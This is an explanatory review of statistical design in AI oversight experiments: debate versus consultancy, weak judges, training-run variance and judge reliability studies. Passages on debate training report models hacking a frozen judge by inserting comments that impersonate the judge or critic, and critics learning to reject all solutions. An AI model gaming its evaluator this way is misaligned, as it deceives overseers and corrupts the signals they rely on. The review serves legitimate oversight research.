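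The new protocol also comes close to OpenTrust. The two systems nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy figures imply that it accepted more than 200 wrong answers on which the systems had agreed and rejected at most two, so its soundness error on those answers was about 99%. Adopting the initial answer of the better system in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, but a judge would need to know which system was better.

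Jiang and colleagues say they assume the systems follow instructions and reason reliably. Under that assumption, their experiment mostly measures how well two systems correct each other. To measure oversight, it would also need systems that deliberately agree on a false answer.

Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each dataset by how well each did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Each figure averages only three results, one per dataset, so the reversal is a reason to vary the judge in future experiments rather than an established effect.

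### The same answers with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these comparisons, between debate and open consultancy. In debate, a critic agrees or disagrees with a proposer's solution, while in open consultancy the proposer defends its solution unopposed.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, scored by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, scored by exact match. Every protocol was tested on the same initial solutions, right and wrong, so no protocol could look better because the proposer happened to write better solutions for it.

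Their main measure was macro-F1, and each of the two scores it averages has the form

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

In the score for incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a miss is one that it accepts, and a false alarm is a correct solution that it rejects. In the score for correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a miss is one that it rejects, and a false alarm is an incorrect solution that it accepts. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the proposers, solves about 74% of the programming problems alone. A judge that accepted all its solutions would be about 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.42 because its score for incorrect solutions would be zero.

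Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare the two protocols' macro-F1, which has no simple standard error because it is not an average of one score per task. They drew a random sample of tasks with replacement, keeping the two verdicts on each task together, then recalculated macro-F1 for both protocols and recorded the difference. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

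They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gains below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Debater and judge | Tasks | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
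| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The first three gains remain significant after correcting for five tests. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these pairings, so nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Adding a second consultant made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one, so more text and computation alone don't explain the gain.

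Elasky and colleagues report that debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections barely changed. (These figures seem to be shares of all verdicts. A reduction that small among incorrect solutions alone could not explain the rise of 21 to 25 points in the F1 score for those solutions, so the soundness error probably fell by more.)

A higher macro-F1 doesn't guarantee better soundness. When the researchers added only the critic's first message to the bare solution, macro-F1 rose by 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 14.0 points for the Claude pairing. The Qwen judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions fell by 35 points. The Claude judge's acceptance rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for incorrect ones. There were fewer than 50 incorrect solutions, so the 8.5-point increase amounts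 to about four puzzles and may be due to chance.

### What the two null results rule out

Elasky and colleagues interpret the last two pairings as showing "no debate lift larger than ~3–5 pp", not as proof that debate has no effect. They base this range on the minimum detectable differences of roughly 3.3 and 4.6 points, calculated by multiplying the standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.7 points by 2.8.

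This is much more informative than "not significant", but the confidence intervals are a better basis for it because they reflect the results as well as the experiment's precision. They exclude gains above 3.7 points for gpt-oss and above 3.1 points for the smaller Qwen pairing.

The logic experiments could not have supported such a conclusion. With 120 puzzles, their standard errors were 4 to 5 points and their minimum detectable differences were about 12 to 14 points, so a true gain of 5 points would usually have gone undetected. Significant gains on the logic puzzles are also more likely to be overestimates than those on code, because only large estimates can reach significance with so few puzzles.

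### Five pairings as five replicates

Across the five pairings in the table, the mean gain is 9.0 points, and combining the five sampling errors gives an interval of roughly 6 to 12. That interval is appropriate if debate will be used only with these models on tasks like these.

A claim about pairings in general takes a different calculation, with the five gains as the data:

1. The mean of 14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 is 9.0.
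2. Their standard deviation is 7.7, so the standard error of the mean is 7.7/√5, or 3.4.
3. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96.
4. The interval is 9.0 ± 9.6, or about −0.6 to 18.5.

Three of the five gains are clearly above zero, but the average gain for pairings in general is not. More tasks would hardly change this, because the standard deviation between pairings is still about 7 points after subtracting the variance due to the limited number of tasks. With unlimited tasks for each of the five pairings, the standard error of the average would fall only from 3.4 to about 3.1 points.

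Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods over several datasets. The test ranks the differences by size, so they don't need to follow a normal distribution. For the five pairings, it gives p = 0.125. With only five values, p could not have been below 0.0625 even if every gain had been positive.

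Elasky and colleagues chose the five pairings from available models, not at random, and the models in each pairing come from the same company. Qwen3.5-35B is the judge in one pairing and the debater in another. The gains also fall into two clusters, which a normal distribution describes poorly. The interval from −0.6 to 18.5 is therefore not a reliable estimate for a wider population of models, but the calculation still shows where the uncertainty comes from and what would reduce it.

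Suppose the differences between pairings have a standard deviation of 7 points and each pairing has its own tasks. The experiment used 3,168 combinations of a pairing and a task. Spreading the same number over more pairings would give:

| Pairings | Tasks in each | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 634 | 3.3 | ±9.0 |
| 10 | 317 | 2.4 | ±5.4 |
| 20 | 158 | 1.8 | ±3.8 |
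| 40 | 79 | 1.4 | ±2.9 |

Twenty pairings with 158 tasks each would be far more informative about pairings in general than five with 634 each, although the estimated gain for each pairing would be less precise. The supply of unrelated models limits this design, because twenty pairings built from four model families would vary less than twenty independent ones, which would make the interval too narrow.

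### Why debate helped some pairings and not others

Knowing which pairings benefit from debate is also more useful than knowing the average over pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, or barely better. The judges also checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did its own verification in 82% of the reviewed verdicts after consultancy but 31% after debate. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that did not exist in the code.

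The explanation is plausible, but five pairings provide little evidence for it. A measure that ranked the pairings at random would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. The researchers also tried other measures, including how much better each model was at checking solutions than at writing them, but those did not separate the three successful pairings from the other two. Trying more measures makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The researchers describe the explanation as a hypothesis.

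Replacing the judge while keeping the same transcripts provides stronger evidence. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while macro-F1 after debate hardly changed. The better judge had less to learn from the critic, as the explanation predicts. Only the judge changed, so differences in subject or proposer cannot account for the result, although the test covers only one model family.

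Errors in the answer key can also make one protocol look worse than another. In earlier experiments by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that were marked wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and their later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. When a faulty test marks a valid solution wrong and good arguments persuade the judge to accept it, the experiment records a soundness error. Debate supplies more arguments, so these errors count against it more.

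### Changing several conditions at once

The judge's instructions mattered nearly as much as the judge. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently, among other things. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and ran both judges again on the same transcripts:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain |
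|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Small differences between the columns are due to rounding. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt cut debate's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points because it improved consultancy. About half the original gain therefore came from instructions that made consultancy perform worse. The researchers report that the original prompt made the judge reject many more correct solutions while preventing it from accepting only a few incorrect ones. It mostly raised the completeness error, so much of the lost gain had little to do with soundness.

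This is a factorial design, in which the experimenter runs every combination of the chosen conditions. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, debate was still 1.9 points better than consultancy. Changing only one condition at a time from the original setup would not have shown this. The simpler prompt alone cut debate's gain by 6.7 points and the stronger judge alone cut it by 10.7. Adding these predicts a cut of 17.4 points, which would make debate 3.4 points worse than consultancy. The 5.3-point difference between this prediction and the actual result is the interaction between judge and prompt. It makes sense because both changes improve the judge's unaided checking, so the second has less left to improve.

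The interaction estimate is uncertain. Treating the four gains as independent gives a standard error of about 3 points and an interval from −0.5 to 11.1. The real interval is probably narrower because all four gains come from the same tasks and transcripts. A bootstrap over tasks could calculate it directly.

*Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) criticises the common advice to engineers to change one factor at a time, because this method cannot deal with interactions. It also wastes data. Suppose an experimenter has 800 verdicts for studying three conditions, each with two options. Changing one condition at a time requires four groups of 200, and each effect comes from comparing 200 verdicts with 200. A factorial design has eight groups of 100, one for each combination of options. Every verdict contributes to all three comparisons, so each effect comes from comparing 400 verdicts with 400,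 and the standard error of each average effect is about 30% smaller.

Kenton and colleagues tested six settings largely one at a time: the number of turns, whether debaters chose the best of several drafts, whether the judge saw worked examples, whether the judge reasoned before answering, whether debaters spoke simultaneously, and the order of the answers. Most made little difference around the default setup, but two settings could still matter in combination. Running all 64 combinations would be expensive. A well-chosen set of 16, called a fractional factorial design, can separate each setting's own effect from interactions between two settings, although it can't separate some of those interactions from each other.

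Judges and prompts are the cheapest conditions to cross, because the experimenter can reuse the transcripts and pay only for new verdicts. Crossing them is worthwhile because the best prompt for one model can be a poor choice for another. The simpler prompt that helped Qwen3.5-35B lowered macro-F1 for gpt-oss-20B under every protocol, by 2.4 to 6.9 points. Formatting problems may explain part of the drop, because the share of debate verdicts the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. An experiment should record such failures. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes debates in which unreadable first verdicts automatically counted as votes for answer A, with no record of how often this happened.

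Crossing models with subjects takes more work because new combinations require new debates, but it would fill the largest gap in current designs. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the Gemini and Claude pairings attempted only logic puzzles, and the Qwen and gpt-oss pairings attempted only programming problems. Debate helped in both logic pairings and in one of three programming pairings, but it is unclear whether the subject or the models made the difference. Running all five pairings on both subjects would separate the two effects for these models and datasets. A claim about subjects in general would still require testing many more than two. Even within one set of topics, results differ between judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy after debate rose for GPT-5.2 and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.

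Testing judges from a different company than the debaters is another priority. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. A judge weaker than the debater may also share some of the debater's mistakes, which would raise the soundness error under every protocol. Shared mistakes might also make the critic less useful, since a critic from the same family could overlook the same flaws. Crossing debaters from two companies with judges from the same two companies, on the same tasks, would show whether debate's gain depends on the debaters and judge sharing a company.

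## Training experiments, where each training run is one replicate

A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts may want to know whether adding a debate opponent would produce a better model. This question is about the training procedure, and each run of the procedure produces one model, so the replicate is the training run. Ten thousand test verdicts can measure one model precisely, but they don't show how much the next model from the same procedure would differ.

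### Why one run is one observation

Training depends partly on chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, determines the order of the training questions and which answers the model tries. In reinforcement learning, the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so one lucky answer early on can change what it tries later.

The earlier variance formula applies here too, with training runs in place of tasks and test questions in place of trials. If the experimenter trains *R* models and tests each on *n* different questions, and the models have an average accuracy of *p* with a standard deviation of σ_r between runs, the variance of the measured average is

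σ_r²/*R* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Rn*), approximately.

If σ_r is 2 percentage points and *p* is 75%, testing one model on 10,000 questions gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while testing four models on 2,500 questions each gives 1.1 points.

Spreads of this size are common. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of AI agents that improve language models, repeated training with three seeds and found standard deviations mostly between one and three points, with a maximum of 6.9. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.8 to 3.1 points on four tasks, but in another case the results from three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed moved a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, since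 the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the measured value.

Repeating the evaluation cannot replace repeating the training. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of training for command-line agents, ran its whole evaluation three times on each selected model. It correctly describes the resulting standard deviation as the variability of the evaluation, and notes that measuring variability between trained models requires separate training runs.

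### Studies with one run per protocol, or none

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported an early attempt to train debaters. Versions of Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to questions about a hidden text, and reinforcement learning rewarded the more convincing argument. A judge model learned from the correct answers at the same time. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. These figures come from checkpoints (saved copies of a model) within a single training run, so they count as one replicate. Radhakrishnan also found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so the gain is better evidence for training judges than for training debaters.

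Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. Their results come from checkpoints of one final round of training for debate and one for consultancy. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the starting debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultant did not produce a similar gain.

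A p-value that small implies a standard error of at most about 0.8 points, but this standard error leaves out the variation between training runs. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.06. The result would still be encouraging, but much less certain.

The same caution applies to only some of Arnesen and colleagues' comparisons. Judges were right 68% of the time after reading one consultancy and 75% of the time after reading consultancies for both answers together. The same trained consultants produced both figures, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gap. Debate's 77% comes from separately trained models, so its 2-point lead over the paired consultancies could easily be due to chance differences between training runs.

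An earlier progress report on the project, *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), described a different pattern, in which judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill even in the versions without an opponent. The models and the length of the debates changed between the two reports, so the later contrast with consultancy may be due to the new design or to chance in training. One run of each design is not enough to tell which.

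In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues let the proposer write its own solution to a mathematics problem instead of assigning it a side. They compared two forms of debate with consultancy and with training on the correct answers, using one random seed. With a weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate proposers than consultancy did. But in the longer form of debate, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the completeness error rose as the judge rejected more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues warn about the sample size and say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

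They put the cost of a 100-step run at about $250, so more seeds would have been affordable, at least with a model of that size.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, did no training at all. They imitated it by generating many solutions to each question and favouring those that did best with the judge. If a pool holds *N* solutions, the one ranked *k*th from the bottom wins a random draw of *n* with probability

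(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

When ten solutions are drawn from a set of 50, the top solution is chosen 18% of the time. Increasing the number drawn, *n*, imitates stronger training, and the researchers could apply the same method to critiques and rebuttals. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting its best critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further.

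This method avoids variation between training runs, so each question is one replicate. The main experiment had 28 questions in three subjects, too few to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. Gould and colleagues resampled questions first, then solutions, then critiques, which correctly accounts for the small number of questions. They call the result inconclusive. Their method treats each question separately, so it cannot detect a model learning a trick that fools the judge on every question. At about $500 each, the 28 questions would cost as much as 56 of Wells and colleagues' training runs.

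### A comparison with repeated runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a training study that did repeat its runs. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with half the questions held out for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was frozen, meaning that its weights never changed. It could solve 66.7% of the validation questions itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. There were three kinds of training:

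- **Baseline.** The model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate.** A second copy of the model first criticises the solution, within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. If the proposer's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. Both copies share the same weights, so training updates them together.
- **Verified rewards.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

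The researchers used the answer key to measure the first two kinds of training but not to provide rewards. They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of right answers it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

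Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC partly because it can reveal both a proposer who gets wrong answers accepted and a critic who gets right answers rejected.

Although the MCC is less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of right and wrong answers, it still depends somewhat on that mix, which changes as the model learns. In terms of the soundness error *s*, the completeness error *c*, the share of false answers *f* and the share of answers accepted *q*, it equals

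(1 − *s* − *c*) × √[*f*(1 − *f*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))].

With a soundness error of 30% and a completeness error of 5%, the MCC is 0.69 whether the model is right 65% or 75% of the time. If the MCC falls sharply while the model's accuracy stays in that range, the judge's error rates must have changed.

In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily. The reward kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then declined, which suggests a rising soundness error. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

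| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verified rewards | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

### Thousands of answers, but seven runs

Kenton and colleagues give a probability of 0.9987 that debate's peak accuracy is higher than the baseline's. They calculated it as follows:

1. For each run, they found the point in training where validation accuracy was highest, using a moving window of three steps.
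2. They took all the validation answers in that window and pooled them with those from the other runs of the same protocol.
3. For *k* right answers out of *n*, they described the uncertainty about the true accuracy with a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution.
4. They drew 100,000 random values from each protocol's distribution. Debate's value was higher in 99.87% of the draws.

The published intervals imply that the pools contained about 6,600 answers for debate and 9,600 for the baseline, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.7 points if every answer is independent. Kenton and colleagues warn that several answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. This correlation makes the probability of 0.9987 too high. A design effect of 4, for example, would double the standard error and lower the probability to about 0.93.

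Correcting for repeated questions would still leave out differences between training runs. A t-test on the seven runs' peaks would include them. With three runs and four, the 2.1-point difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level only if

2.1 / (*S* × √(1/3 + 1/4)) > 2.57,

where *S* is the standard deviation between runs of the same protocol. That requires *S* to be below about 1.1 points. The researchers say that the debate runs varied about as much as the baseline runs, but they do not give a figure.

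Sampling noise alone could use up most of that allowance. If every run of a protocol contributed equally to its pool, each debate peak came from about 1,650 answers and each baseline peak from about 3,200. Even if all the trained models were equally good, sampling noise would give their measured peaks a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. The test would usually be significant only if real differences between runs were smaller than about 0.5 points.

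The next table shows what other values of *S* would mean. The last column assumes equal numbers of runs and a true difference of 2.1 points.

| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Smallest significant difference with three and four runs (points) | Runs per protocol for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 34 |

At Wells and colleagues' prices, 16 training runs for each of two protocols would cost about $8,000. Training a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash costs far more, so a 2-point difference may be too small to be worth confirming at that scale.

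The four debate runs were also not exact repeats. Three had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them because their training curves and peaks were similar. Pooling is reasonable for a claim about debate with short critiques in general, and the similarity suggests that the exact limit matters little. But with only one run at each setting, an effect of the word limit can't be distinguished from random variation between seeds.

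### Choosing the peak and scoring it on the same answers

The peak accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose each run's best window and to measure its accuracy. The same selection bias occurs when researchers pick the most persuasive of several provers and report its original score.

The bias probably favours debate. Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so many later windows had nearly the same true accuracy, and any of them could have produced an inflated maximum by chance. The baseline's accuracy rose and then fell, so fewer windows were near its peak. Each debate window also seems to have contained fewer answers, which makes its score noisier.

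Suppose debate had ten equally good, independent windows and the baseline had three. With fresh questions in each window, choosing the best window would add about 1.6 points to debate's score and 0.7 to the baseline's. This 0.9-point gap would account for nearly half of the 2.1-point difference. The bias would be smaller if the windows shared questions, because the luck of drawing easy questions would then affect all of them equally.

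Other training studies show how much the choice of checkpoint can affect results. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), using each benchmark's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, found average gaps of 5.5 to 13.6 points between the best checkpoint and the last five, depending on the training method. Some of that gap arose because performance really did decline, as on one task where a method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%.

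In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) chose checkpoints on one set of questions and tested them on another. Across 60 mathematics runs, the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy beat the final ones by only 0.01 points on average (interval −0.33 to +0.35). These runs used ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, with no judge for the model to exploit, so a late decline was less likely than in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

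Chang and colleagues also describe a way to measure the bias: split the questions in half, choose the checkpoint on one half, and score it on both. Applying this to the seven runs would require no further training. Comparing the protocols at a step fixed in advance would avoid this bias. It would also be closer to ordinary use, where a developer has no answer key for finding the peak.

### The ratio of 45%

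Kenton and colleagues also summarise their result as debate recovering about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

This ratio is much less certain than the accuracies used to calculate it. The 77.3% comes from a single run. If another seed had given 75.3%, the ratio would be 79%, and at 79.3% it would be 32%. The researchers expect runs with verified rewards to vary less, because the answer checker always grades a given answer the same way. That is plausible, but the model's attempts and the order of the questions still vary between runs.

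The ratio's numerator is uncertain too. If choosing the peak inflated debate's lead by 1 point, the ratio would fall to about 24%. The data show that debate's measured peak lay between the other two, but they don't support the claim that debate closed nearly half the gap.

### What the judge-performance curves support

The difference between the MCC curves is stronger evidence than the difference between the peaks, because it develops over many training steps and so does not depend on choosing a lucky window. In the baseline, the model also learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The researchers did not see this behaviour late in debate training.

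With only seven runs, a test based solely on their order could not reach the two-sided 5% level. If protocol made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three baseline runs had the three lowest final MCCs, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057. The argument therefore also depends on the size of the difference and on results from other set-ups. Kenton and colleagues say that a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the MCC held up worst in the baseline, better with a critic and best when the proposer could also reply. They give numbers of runs only for the main comparison, so this ordering may depend on single runs.

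Debate and the baseline also differed in their training setup, which more seeds would not fix. Debate's learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each debate batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Slower learning might have delayed hacking without preventing it. The long plateau in accuracy under debate is some evidence against this explanation. A baseline run with debate's learning rate would test it, but the three baseline runs differed only in their seeds.

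The result also applies only to debate with short critiques. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every question by writing long attacks, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking by the critic unless the designer restricts the players. Wells and colleagues saw a similar failure, so future experiments need to report the completeness error as well as the soundness error throughout training.

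## Repeated-measurement studies of AI judges

An AI judge's verdict on an answer can change with the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the order of the material or a second run. Most of the experiments described so far fixed some of these choices, so they could not show how much each one matters. Repeated-measurement studies vary the choices on the same tasks and measure how much the verdicts change.

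### Predicting a design from a pilot

Generalizability theory treats anything the experimenter could have chosen differently as a possible source of error. First, a pilot combines several tasks, judges, wordings and repeats, and the analyst splits the variance of the results into components. A component can come from a single source, such as a judge who is lenient with everything, or from a combination, such as a judge who is lenient with one AI system in particular. The analyst then divides each component by the number of tasks, judges or repeats over which a planned experiment would average it. The sum of these values predicts the precision of a design before anyone runs it.

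The accuracy of the prediction depends on which judges the pilot includes and how many. Results from three similar judges can't show how a very different judge would behave. Any three judges also give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary, just as three training seeds give only a rough estimate of how much training runs vary.

### When a second judge is worth more than more tasks

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed about 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers. Nine AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The main comparison used 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and four sets of questions, including MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended chat questions.

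When the same judges score two systems on the same questions, general difficulty and leniency cancel as before, which leaves four components. Anand prints two of them for MT-Bench, and the other two follow from the published reliability figures:

| Source of variation | Variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions suit some systems better | 0.286 | More questions |
| Some judges favour some systems | 0.029 | More judges |
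| Some judges favour some systems on particular questions | 0.267 | More questions or judges |
| The same judge scores the same answer differently | About 0.10 | More questions, judges or repeats |

The variance of the difference between two systems is twice the sum of these components, each divided by the numbers that reduce it. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, that is

2 × (0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/30) = 0.10,

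which gives a standard error of 0.32 points. Other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Scores per system | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one judge | 30 | 0.32 |
| 60 questions, one judge | 60 | 0.28 |
| 30 questions, two judges | 60 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited questions, one judge | Unlimited | 0.24 |

Adding a second judge improves precision more than adding 30 questions, though both require 30 extra scores. One judge would need more than 500 questions to match the precision of two judges on 30 questions. Doubling the judges halves the judge term, 0.029, while doubling the questions halves the question term, 0.286/*n*. Both changes shrink the remaining terms equally, so the second judge improves precision more once *n* exceeds 0.286/0.029, or about ten questions.

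Anand gives 0.63 points as the minimum detectable difference for the first design. This is 1.96 standard errors, and an experiment would detect a true difference of that size only half the time. At the usual 80% power, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.9 points. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected were smaller than 0.63 points, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale.

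The size of the judge component depends on which judges are in the study. Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand calculated how many judges a study with 30 MT-Bench questions would need for 80% of the variance in the systems' average scores to reflect real differences between systems. The estimate was 25 judges when based on all nine and five when based on only the six current models.

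Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers also helped, cutting the number of judges needed on matched material from 18 to three.

The judge component almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores. The final analysis of that test included only four judges and 11 systems, and it showed an order effect: a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Anand did not test judges who accept or reject a single answer, so these variances can't be used to plan a soundness experiment. The equivalent component in a soundness experiment is how much a protocol's advantage varies from judge to judge. It may be large, since replacing the judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment cut debate's gain from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

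A second judge also has to be a different model to add much information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports the accuracy of majority votes among repeated samples from one judge. On LLMBar, a difficult set of answer pairs, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the questions with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors on repeated samples was at least 0.94, so five votes contained little more information than one.

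### Judge choice in a safety test

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the same theory to AILuminate, a test of whether AI systems give unsafe responses. Three AI judges rated 141 responses from four systems, with up to five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The variance of the average safety rating split up as follows:

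| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wording affecting some judges more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Messing then predicted the precision of 360 other designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the design with one judge and one wording.

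In Messing's applications that used a judge, the choice of judge was usually the largest source of error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the first priority.

Intervals that leave out the judge component of variance are too narrow, and more data makes this worse. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses. Three AI judges scored the same pairs, each using five prompt wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, they contained the average over all 15 judge-wording combinations only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one particular judge's result.

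The 43.8% figure is rough because it comes from three judges. It also matters less for comparing protocols than for measuring one, because only differences in how much each judge benefits from a protocol affect the comparison. Messing's model omits the corresponding component for AI systems, which Anand measured.

### Perfectly consistent and still wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every rerun, but it is right only half the time if the right answer comes first half the time.

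*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that real AI judges can be consistent and still favor answers in one position. The study collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges and measured both consistency and position bias for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. All runs used a temperature of zero, which accounts for some of the consistency.

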